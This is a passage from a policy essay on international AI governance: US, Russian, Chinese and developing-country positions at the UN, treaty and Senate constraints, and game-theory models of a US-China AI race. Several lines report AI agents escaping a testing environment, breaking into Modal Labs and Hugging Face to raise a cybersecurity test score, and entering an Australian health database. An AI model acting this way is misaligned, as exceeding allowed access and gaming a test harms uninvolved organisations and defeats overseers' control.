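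This worry is serious, and people on the other side share a version of it. Yoshua Bengio had warned at the same meeting that AI could concentrate power in a few companies or countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council a year later that "labs in San Francisco" should not make the most important decisions alone. Power can also concentrate without international rules, and American policy may add to this. Kratsios wanted to make American AI the "global gold standard" and export complete packages of it, which he presented as a way for partners to build "sovereign AI ecosystems". A country that depends on American chips and models would gain useful technology, but a later American government might be able to cut off its access.

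The fear of concentrated power is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid creating a powerful new authority than to avoid a ban that each state enforces at home.

Finally, Kratsios called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that endanger progress. The best argument for this view starts with the harm done by delay. If AI can speed up the search for treatments, slowing the industry means that people will die who could have been treated. A rule against a speculative catastrophe does this harm now, and as long as no catastrophe happens, the rule's supporters can always cite that as evidence that it is working. If governments banned everything that someone could imagine leading to disaster, they would permit very little.

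But Kratsios gave no estimate of the risk and no reason to think it small. Calling a concern ideological does not show that it is mistaken. He should also have weighed the harm from delay against the chance of an irreversible harm, but did not. Later events have weakened this argument more than the other three. By the time he returned to the Council a year later, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment, and another had entered an Australian government health database. Neither incident threatened humanity's survival, but people could no longer dismiss loss of control as purely hypothetical.

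### Whether a treaty takes sovereignty away

Sovereignty is the argument American officials have used most consistently, and international courts dealt with a version of it a century ago. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to Poland, pass through the Kiel Canal. Germany wanted to remain neutral between Poland and Soviet Russia, which had signed a peace treaty only days earlier and had not yet ratified it. However, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations with which it was at peace. Germany argued that the treaty could not take away its sovereign right to apply its own neutrality rules.

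The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled against Germany in 1923. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but it did not regard a promise to do or not do something as giving up sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

A government that agrees never to let AI launch nuclear weapons is using its authority the way the Court described. It has chosen the rule, and its own officials carry it out. If the treaty has a withdrawal clause, as arms control treaties usually do, a later government can leave.

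The Court's ruling against Germany is not a perfect precedent for every state. The Court held Germany to the Treaty of Versailles, although Germany had signed it after losing a war and had little choice about the terms. A small country might fairly say that its consent to a text written by great powers would be just as nominal. The United States could not say this about a red line on frontier AI, because no such line could be global without US agreement.

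The sovereignty objection is much stronger against an international authority that can write new rules, because a state that joins one consents in advance to decisions it has not seen. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's suggestion that a technical body set and revise a treaty's thresholds would require such consent. A majority of experts could in principle lower a threshold enough to prohibit an American product that was lawful when the United States joined. Negotiators could meet the objection by letting each state reject a revision, though states might then be bound by different limits.

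An inspector who can enter a laboratory intrudes on a country's territory but does not make its laws. The United States has already accepted such inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows an international organisation to inspect American chemical plants. So the United States might accept a specific ban, even one with outside checks, despite its general objections to "global governance".

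### Whether Washington has accepted a ban that states would enforce themselves

Kratsios's praise for cooperation between statesmen was compatible with an agreement of this kind, and there were a few signs of interest. The day before Kratsios's 2025 speech, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. He was offering to strengthen an existing ban, and the plan would not have limited what AI systems anyone could build.

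The United States mostly resisted other states' proposals for steps towards limits on AI itself. In November 2025, it voted in a General Assembly committee against a resolution on autonomous weapons that anticipated negotiations on a legal instrument.

The United States later opposed even the Scientific Panel, a body with no authority that the General Assembly had created by consensus. When the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

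The sovereignty argument in its strict form cannot explain that vote, because a panel that assesses evidence takes no decisions away from governments. A defender could say that advice tends to become authority. Once a UN panel has called a capability unacceptably dangerous, governments that ignore it have to explain themselves, and diplomats may start to draft rules from its findings. That worry is reasonable, but it would count against almost any international discussion of AI risk, including the technical work that states would need before writing a narrow ban.

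Later that month, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Unlike his sentence in New York, this one did not mention international bodies or central control. Yet the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier, joined more than eighty countries, including China, in endorsing the one from New Delhi. That declaration was voluntary, and the Declaration on AI Opportunity, in June, was also a political document without the legal duties of a treaty.

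The Security Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, when France, which held the presidency, convened a briefing for ministers. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

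In 2025 Kratsios praised American companies for making AI more reliable. At a later UN meeting, the heads of two of the leading ones asked governments for controls. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe, and asked for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify what frontier systems can do.

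Kratsios replied that concerns about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Turkish news agency Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he also rejected any attempt to build a "globalist" system for controlling superintelligence and said that countries should make their own rules.

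In his 2026 speech, Kratsios no longer relied on his claim from the year before that worry about catastrophic risk was an ideological fixation. He argued instead that such worries did not justify a pause or new global institutions, and said that the United States was taking steps to keep progress safe. This position is more defensible, because a person can take the risk seriously and still think that national governments will handle it better. His objection was also broader. In 2025 he had attacked efforts by international bodies to take control, and he now also warned about where talks between governments might lead.

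The United States could accept Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons under the principles Kratsios stated. He had objected to a pause and to a world regulator, and the ban would require neither. States could enforce it through their own criminal law and regulators, and American law already prohibits biological weapons. By late November, however, the United States had not accepted any binding international prohibition specific to AI.

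President Trump's remarks that autumn varied more than his adviser's. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he rejected the slowdown endorsed by the heads of several AI companies and saw leadership in AI as central to the contest with China. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

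The administration's wider foreign policy was consistent with this position. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that "there is no global government", according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026). A day later his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said in a briefing that the United States would "never put international order above US interests", as reported in Watkins's *International system 'broken' and US will continue to act alone, Rubio says* (2026). Under Rubio's principle, the United States could still join a treaty that it judged to be in its interests, but an appeal to shared global responsibility, such as the Global Call's, was unlikely to persuade this administration.

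Trump then softened his tone. In October he announced a national task force on superintelligence, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These later remarks show more willingness to treat AI as dangerous, though mostly as a problem for American institutions to handle. The administration had also reached a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents, which suggests that it would deal directly with a rival when it saw a benefit. It had not changed its position on international authority. It was harder to tell whether it would accept a ban without such an authority, because its officials usually answered proposals for such a ban and for global regulators with the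 same sentence.

### The Senate's two-thirds rule

Even a president who wanted a binding ban would still need the Senate's consent, because the Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if "two thirds of the Senators present concur". If all 100 senators are present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs substantial support from both.

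Some treaties do win the two-thirds Senate vote they need. In 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. Fifteen years later the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed by 61 to 38, five votes short, although its supporters pointed out that it followed American law closely. Opponents said it would threaten American sovereignty and let a UN committee interfere in how parents raised their children. The committee could only make recommendations. An AI treaty with an oversight body would probably meet similar objections, whatever the body's powers.

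Presidents make most international agreements without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. Congress can approve an agreement by a simple majority in each house, and the president can make some agreements alone. Either kind can bind the United States under international law as firmly as a treaty approved by the Senate. For arms control, however, a federal statute requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the government accepts a militarily significant limit on its forces or weapons. President Nixon relied on an act of Congress in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles.

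A simple majority is easier to get than two-thirds, but in September 2026 Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. Congress would probably have to pass a law in any case if the ban covered what companies build, because an international commitment by the government does not automatically create an offence that American prosecutors can charge a company with.

A binding Security Council resolution would create an international duty for the United States without a new Senate treaty vote, because the Senate approved the UN Charter in 1945. This route would be unusual, and it would need the president's consent because the United States can veto any such resolution. Kratsios twice rejected global governance at the Council, but a willing president could accept a narrow ban there fairly quickly if the other permanent members agreed.

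The United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. Presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without asking the Senate, as Trump did in 2019 with the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. A government negotiating an AI ban with the United States has to consider whether 67 senators would approve it and whether the next president would keep it.

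## Russia, China and developing countries on who should write the rules

Few governments share the American wish to keep the UN out of AI governance. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations raised AI than climate change. Raising AI does not imply support for any particular rule, but many speakers asked for international rules of some kind. They disagreed about who should write them and for what purpose.

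A government's enthusiasm for the UN is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would accept a red line. Some governments want the UN to impose prohibitions, while others want it to spread technology or keep decisions away from the United States and its allies.

### Russia's objections to the Security Council

When the UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, Russia objected to holding the discussion there. According to the UN transcript, its delegate found it hard to see how "the generic topic of artificial intelligence" fitted the Council's mandate to maintain international peace and security.

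The delegate also complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" among the Council's fifteen members, and said that states wanting to keep their technological lead might use the Council to impose self-serving rules. Membership figures partly support the complaint of overrepresentation. Six of the fifteen members at the time, or 40%, belonged to NATO, whose 32 members make up about a sixth of the UN. However, because Russia has a veto, Western members could use the Council to promote their ideas about AI but not to bind Russia.

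Russia's broadest complaint was about the AI summits that Western governments and their partners had organised outside the UN, at Bletchley in Britain, in Seoul and in Paris. Its delegate said that most developing countries had not been invited to Seoul, and called the system of rules emerging from such meetings dangerous because it "explicitly divides AI applications into good and bad". On this view, a small group of countries would decide for everyone else which uses were responsible.

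Taken literally, this would rule out every red line, since a prohibition has to separate what it forbids from what it allows. Russia seems to be objecting instead to who decides what is forbidden. If so, a treaty open to all states would largely meet the objection, because each state would help draft the list of prohibitions and none would have to accept it.

Russia asked the other members not to assume that its view of the Council applied to the UN as a whole. It wanted the UN to coordinate work on AI, and welcomed the new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. It preferred to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks in a new UN body on digital security, and military AI in the expert group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission. All states can take part in these bodies on equal terms. The bodies work by consensus, so Russia could still block a result, as could any other participant.

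This route is slow. The Russian delegate said that the bodies dealing with military AI had not yet agreed on basic terminology, and gave this as a reason to keep the subject out of the Council for now. Someone who wanted a prohibition soon could instead see it as a reason to seek one in another forum.

Russia had made much the same case in December 2024. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* records Russia's warning against states that impose rules on others "while exempting themselves from those same rules". The Russian delegate also said that AI algorithms must reflect the "cultural and national specifics of each civilization". That requirement would make it hard to agree on a ban on manipulation or social scoring, where governments differ about what is acceptable, but it matters much less for a ban on helping terrorists make a plague.

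Russia described the danger in stronger terms than the United States did. Its delegate said in 2025 that a race to build AI without enough attention to safety could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". But Russia did not propose a limit to prevent this. It asked for respect for state sovereignty and for AI developers to comply with national laws, which in Russia include censorship laws.

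### Whether AI falls within the Council's mandate

Several governments responded to Russia, explicitly or implicitly. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, argued that AI's far-reaching effect on peace and security "by its very nature, requires action by the Security Council", which has primary responsibility for peace under the UN Charter. She asked for regular briefings on AI from the Secretary-General and was willing to consider a formal Council statement that international law must guide decisions about AI.

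France's representative made a narrower claim, saying that the Council has a specific role and should add to the work of other UN bodies on matters within the Council's existing mandate, such as preventing conflict and keeping the peace. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, went further and wanted the Council to "govern the age of AI" as it had once risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons.

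Guyana's foreign minister said that parties to conflicts had used AI to get around the Council's sanctions. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that in the fighting between India and Pakistan that year, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions against another. These are drones that wait over an area until they find a target. Asif argued that AI makes it easier to start a war and leaves diplomats less time to stop one.

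These examples only partly answer Russia's objection. Sanctions and war are plainly the Council's responsibility, whatever technology is involved. That does not mean the Council should set rules for civilian AI in general, and France did not ask it to. Russia's own warning about an AI race is harder to reconcile with its position, since a danger to humanity's future would surely count as a threat to peace.

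The UN Charter lets the Security Council decide what threatens peace, and no court routinely reviews its decisions. The Council's resolution 1540 treated the possible spread of a whole class of weapons to terrorists as a threat, without waiting for an attack, so the legal case for acting on some AI dangers is fairly good. In practice, the Council can do only what its five permanent members will tolerate, and in 2025 two of them, for quite different reasons, did not want it to govern AI.

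### China's support for the UN and limits on its own developers

China, unlike Russia, supported the Council's involvement. At the same meeting, its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in advancing global AI governance "indispensable". He wanted the UN as a whole to play the central part. The previous December, China's delegate had said that AI is "not a cake for a small group of people".

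Ma said that people must keep control of AI and that fully autonomous lethal weapons must not be allowed to emerge. He asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI, and wanted the Council to pay attention to misuse by terrorists and criminals. Parts of this sound like red lines, but Ma did not propose a treaty to prohibit what he warned against, or say how anyone would check whether states complied.

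Much of the speech was about access to technology. Ma opposed "decoupling", cutting supply chains, and "erecting high fences around a small yard". The last phrase refers to the American policy of tightly restricting a few important technologies, including the advanced chips used to train AI. He also asked states not to define national security too broadly.

China has some reason to call American restrictions on chip sales unfair, because they single it out. The complaint also matters for enforcing a limit on frontier AI. If a treaty relied on controlling who could buy advanced chips, China might see it as an extension of the American policy it already opposes. It would be more likely to accept controls that also applied to American companies.

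China has actively supported the UN. It led a resolution on closing the gap in access to AI, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024, four months after the American-led one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* carries the Associated Press's view that the two resolutions showed that both rivals were determined to be key players and were cooperating on these first steps. Ma also promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, and recalled China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. When the General Assembly voted to appoint the Scientific Panel in February 2026, China urged the panel to treat building countries' capacity as a "core issue", according to the United Nations.

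None of this requires Chinese companies to stop doing anything. In his 2025 speech, Ma said that AI research and development should follow international law and "shared values of humanity", but he did not offer to accept a binding international limit on Chinese developers. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* described China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework. That position differs meaningfully from that of the United States, but it falls well short of asking for inspectors.

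China restricts its developers at home, in some ways more tightly than the United States does. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the Chinese public, and mostly regulate the content that models produce. They do not apply to firms and laboratories that develop a system without offering it to that public, so, like the Council of Europe's treaty, they could miss a dangerous system that a laboratory kept in-house. The rules show that the Chinese government can control its AI companies when it wants to, but not that it would promise other governments to do so.

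China can support a central role for the UN with little risk, because no UN body can impose a limit on it without its consent. The United States has the same protection but still opposes UN governance, so China's position does make negotiations easier to start. A better test of China's intentions would be its response to a draft treaty that included a specific duty, such as a ban on training systems to replicate themselves, and a way to check whether Chinese laboratories complied.

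### Access, dependence and exclusion

Many poorer countries worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about losing control of it. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Security Council in September 2025 that 38% of Africa had internet coverage, compared with a world average above 68%. The continent has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Attaf added that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology, and said that Africa refused to be "a lab rat", especially for military uses.

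Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of the risk of "digital colonialism", because companies and governments elsewhere often control the technology and data that African communities rely on. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, set AI alongside the ships that had carried Africans into slavery and the gunpowder that had killed them in large numbers. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm that could follow when a few countries and companies hold "such immense power over the rest of the world".

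These governments also asked for prohibitions. Kabba wanted an outright ban on using tools containing generative AI against civilians and civilian infrastructure. Asif said states should prohibit AI applications that lack meaningful human control. In December 2024 Algeria called for a binding framework against the misuse of military AI, and in 2025 it insisted that a human must make any decision to use lethal force. Somalia asked for clear global standards and ways to hold those who misuse AI to account.

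Kabba's ban would add less than it seems to, because the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. Still, the speeches show that a state can be concerned about access and also support prohibitions. All four states held elected seats on the Council and used them to ask for more rules.

A year later the debate had moved to slowing down frontier AI, and the tension was easier to see. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls for a slower pace seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his statement and others from the same week. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said more bluntly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

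Developing countries disagree about who should write the rules. Turkey's president asked for a UN convention on AI, the most direct request for a treaty in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection, though he described a general legal framework rather than a prohibition. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models to suit its goals. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI before harm occurs, a position close to Washington's. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that because AI will affect every state, every state should have had the chance to shape the rules.

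South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo cited the minerals they supply when claiming a say in AI. Those minerals could give them some bargaining power, though probably not much, especially if states followed Volker Türk's suggestion to bring the countries in AI's supply chains into an agreement. Congo dominates cobalt mining, for example, but most cobalt goes into batteries rather than AI chips.

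### When a prohibition protects poorer states and when it preserves others' lead

Dar's warning about gatekeeping applies much more to some red lines than to others. One way to tell them apart is to ask who may still carry out the prohibited activity once the rule is in force.

A state with little AI of its own usually gains from a ban that applies to every country. Sierra Leone would give up nothing under a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and it would be less likely to suffer from a war it had no part in. A ban on releasing AI agents that attack power grids or hospitals would most help countries with weak cyber defences.

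Guyana's foreign minister described autonomous weapons as "accessible, inexpensive, and easy to produce", and worried that armed groups would use them for that reason. A small army facing a large one might also want them for the same reason. A ban would protect a weak state from its neighbour's autonomous weapons but also deprive it of a cheap means of defence.

A cap on frontier AI capabilities would initially restrain only the few companies near it, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Other countries would gain time to catch up, and would be safer if the danger turned out to be real. However, the leading companies would presumably keep the systems they had already built. If the treaty let them keep using and selling those systems but stopped others from building similar ones, it would turn a temporary lead into a legal privilege. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides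 states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and Pakistan has never joined it.

Licensing raises a milder form of the same problem. Kratsios's point that costly rules favour large companies applies to countries too. If developers had to prove their systems safe before release, after a few years only rich countries might have licensed systems, and other countries would have to buy from them. The American and Nigerian objections overlap here, even though American companies would probably benefit from licensing.

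The hardest conflict may be over open models, which anyone can download and run. Countries that cannot afford to train a frontier system can adapt an open one to their own languages and needs, and a foreign company cannot switch it off. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons would especially restrict open models. Such a ban would make poorer countries safer from an engineered pandemic but more dependent on foreign companies.

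Negotiators could reduce these burdens without weakening the ban by giving all parties a say in setting thresholds, applying the limits first to the countries with the most advanced systems, and guaranteeing access to the AI that remains legal. The bargain could also include a proposed fund to build countries' capacity, which Congo's prime minister backed in September 2026. Rich states would have to pay for it, though, and safety campaigners would have to accept a treaty that covered development as well as prohibitions.

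### The vote of November 2026

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian news reports gave 42 abstentions. The supporters made up only about two-fifths of the UN's 193 members. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

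The draft covered the first year of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and supported both. It affirmed the UN's central coordinating role in discussions of AI. It called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty", the preservation of cultural and linguistic diversity, and action on the digital divide, as the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

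Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). It had thirteen paragraphs, prohibited nothing and left out military AI. Many of the states voting against it would normally support its clause on respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The objection was probably about open-source software, since РАПСИ reports that one of the complaints Russia heard during the talks was that the draft paid too much attention to open-source technology. Russia said it had removed the most contentious passages before the vote.

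Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected instead that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. The objection probably goes back to the compromise of August 2025 that created the two bodies. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that an early draft of that resolution mentioned a later General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The next draft provided for negotiations on a joint declaration. In the final version, states settled for feeding the Dialogue's results into a planned review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. A Russian resolution a year later could look like an attempt to reopen that bargain and pre-empt the review.

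Russia denied that it was creating a duplicate process. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Moscow had not meant to break the consensus on AI. He accused Western states of using tricks to postpone important decisions, and said some governments did not want the text to mention aid for developing countries or the concentration of technology in a few hands. That may be true of some governments, but Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Even some governments that did not oppose the draft had reservations. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the mandates of the two UN bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

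The 57 votes against the draft were not votes against UN work on AI or against prohibitions. Nine months earlier, only the United States and Paraguay had opposed appointing the Scientific Panel, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The EU opposed the draft but has banned several uses of AI in its own law. North Korea co-sponsored the draft, but that is no evidence that it would accept limits on what it does with AI.

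The vote does show that governments could no longer count on consensus, even for a text that required almost nothing of them. They had adopted both General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and the one of August 2025 without a vote. The sponsor probably mattered a good deal, given Russia's relations with Western governments since its invasion of Ukraine. In February, Ukraine had abstained in the vote on the Scientific Panel's membership because of an expert Russia had nominated.

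This is awkward for the Global Call, whose organisers hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting states to negotiate on red lines. A divided Assembly could still pass one by a similar margin. The right states would be more likely to attend the talks if the resolution's sponsors came from several camps, as Spain and Costa Rica did in 2025, and had agreed beforehand what poorer countries would get in return. Even then, a majority made up mostly of states that cannot build frontier AI could not make the United States or China attend.

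## Whether rival states have reason to accept a limit

The United States and China would join talks on a red line and keep to any agreement only if each expected to be better off. Many people doubt that both ever would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for a treaty on AI safety "fanciful" in 2024. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and disputes it. The doubt makes sense even if neither government is reckless, because a state that wants everyone to hold back may still race if it fears what will happen if it stops and its rival does not.

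### A simple model of the race

This illustration uses invented numbers. Two evenly matched states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each racer imposes an expected harm *d* on both states, so two racers do twice as much harm as one. The table shows one state's results, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the states do | Payoff | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1.5 | *d* = 2.5 |
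|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 − *d* | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| This state restrains and its rival races | 0 − *d* | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Both race | 2 − 2*d* | 1 | −1 | −3 |

At *d* = 0.5, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing brings 3.5 instead of 3 if the rival restrains, and 1 instead of −0.5 if the rival races. So both states race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain does little to prevent racing, because a state gains by breaking it even when it is certain that the other will keep its promise.

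At *d* = 1.5, each state does best by matching the other. If its rival restrains, a state gains 3 by restraining and 2.5 by racing. If its rival races, it loses 1 by racing and 1.5 by restraining. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to restrain if the other does but doesn't want to be the only one restraining.

At *d* = 2.5, restraint is better than racing, whatever the rival does. It yields a payoff of 3 instead of 1.5 if the rival restrains itself, and a loss of 2.5 instead of 3 if the rival races, so each state would stop even without a treaty.

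A treaty's task depends on how dangerous governments believe the race to be, because their incentives change at *d* = 1 and *d* = 2. Below 1, the treaty must change those incentives. At *d* = 0.5, for example, a state gains 0.5 by cheating, so the resulting penalties or lost benefits would have to exceed 0.5. Between 1 and 2, the treaty only has to assure each state that the other is holding back, mainly through verification.

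Changing states' incentives is probably much harder than assuring them that their rivals will comply. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They think a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma already.

### How the result depends on the assumptions

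Published models of the race mostly support this pattern. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The report concludes that incentives will keep favouring speed until countries can use a shared understanding of the danger to coordinate.

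In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can adjust their speed at every moment in response to each other, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, only racing is stable, and if it is high, only a slower pace is. In between, either can last. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They also found that cooperation is harder when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

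The illustration assumes that both states always prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which someone who thinks fast progress benefits everyone would reject. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) instead assumes that each developer gains 1 by setting off a process in which AI builds ever better AI. If each such process also does an expected harm of 0.25 to both developers, each gets 0.5 when both go ahead, and both prefer that to stopping. Rivals in that position have no reason to want a treaty.

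If one escaped system would be enough to cause the catastrophe, a second racer may add little to the danger. In the illustration, two racers would then get 2 − *d* each, while a state that held back against a racer would get −*d*. Racing against a racing rival would be better by 2, however large *d* was, so no state would ever stop alone. Conitzer compares this to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is lighting candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. States may therefore still need a treaty when the danger is very high, even though such danger removes the temptation to cheat.

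*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) estimates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to pause rather than race. It assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If two evenly matched states are fairly sure what it takes to succeed, and the winner gets everything, the paper's formulas imply that both race when they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each races if the other races and pauses if the other pauses. Above that, both pause regardless of what the other does. If the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

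A government that takes human extinction seriously would presumably be well above the top threshold, while one that imagines an expensive accident might be below the bottom one. The exact figures should be treated cautiously because they depend on the 15%, which comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

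Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is ahead, the leader may pause and the state behind may see a chance to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among players in a simplified race. A leader's restraint may therefore not be enough to persuade its rival to hold back.

### What the model leaves out

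Frontier AI companies race against each other as well as foreign rivals, and they also lobby. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a newsletter article from September 2025, accused AI companies of encouraging fear of China to avoid regulation. A president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about a disaster that might come in ten.

More than two states could race. If two held back while a third raced, the third would still harm them and could overtake them. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players, though few countries can currently build frontier AI.

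The newsletter also pointed out that, near the end of a race, the state in second place has a strong incentive to cripple the leader's AI programme, by force if necessary. The 4 in the illustration therefore overstates the appeal of racing alone. The risk of such an attack could push rivals towards an agreement or towards war.

Disagreement about *d* is perhaps the most serious omission. Suppose one government thinks *d* is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 1.5. The first will race whatever the second does, so the second will race too, even though it would have held back if the first had. If the second thought *d* was 2.5, it would stop alone and let the first get ahead. Persuading the less worried government therefore matters more than making the other more worried.

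### How dangerous governments think AI is

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be harmful. They cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley the same year, and the national AI safety institutes that followed. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and governments can set up institutes without slowing AI development.

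*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter proposals because each country feared falling behind the other. In Washington, lobbyists for technology companies had argued that strict safety rules would give America's advantage to China. In China, the retreat came amid discussion that "failing to develop" was the greatest threat to security. Both governments were behaving as the model predicts when the perceived danger is low or when neither trusts the other to stop, but the evidence does not show which of these conditions applied.

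The American public is more worried about AI than its government is. According to the forum post, 63% of Americans told the pollster Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% said too slowly. These answers don't establish whether people would accept a Chinese lead in order to slow down.

In 2026 governments had real incidents to consider. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July broke into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, apparently to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Other disclosures followed, including the one about Australian health data. Nobody was hurt, but these cases made the shared part of *d* easier to see, because the harm fell on organisations that had not built the agents and had no say in the tests.

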